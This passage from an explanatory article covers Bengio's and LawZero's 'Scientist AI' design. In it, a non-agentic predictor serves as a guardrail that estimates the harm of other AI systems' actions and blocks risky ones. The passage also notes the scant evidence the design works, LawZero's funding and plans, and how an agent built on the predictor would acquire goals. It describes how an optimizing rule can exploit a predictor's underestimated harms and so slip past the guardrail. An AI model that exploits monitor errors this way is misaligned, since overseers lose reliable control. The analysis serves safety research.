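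Finally, the design shifts the choice of outcome to whoever writes the rule. In the bank example, that person in effect decides whether there will be a run. Bengio and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people can read a rule in the code, unlike a goal spread across a network's parameters. They also say that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. But they argue that the definition here need not be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and not what the predictor learns.

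A rule can also exploit the predictor's mistakes. If it compares thousands of options and picks the one with the lowest predicted harm, it will tend to pick one whose harm the predictor underestimates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described this problem for guardrails that supervise AI agents. He proposed that the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the system can reject questions the predictor can't answer well. This helps only where the predictor gives its unreliable answers low reliability estimates.

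### From theory to working products

There is little evidence that either design works in practice. The published test of the counterfactual oracle used a network with one hidden layer and 26 invented companies. The July 2026 paper on the Scientist AI contains no experiments. It describes the program that converts text into records only by listing its requirements.

LawZero says it is building and testing the components step by step. The chipmaker NVIDIA has donated computing resources to train and evaluate them at scale, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action could cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

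In the same 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, compared the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. Bengio agreed that he had presented it this way, but said that the next step after the guardrail is to build an agent. Its code would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and would choose what to do based on those estimates. The predictor inside might still resemble a weather model, but the agent as a whole would choose actions for their effects, so it would have a goal and its safety would need a separate argument.
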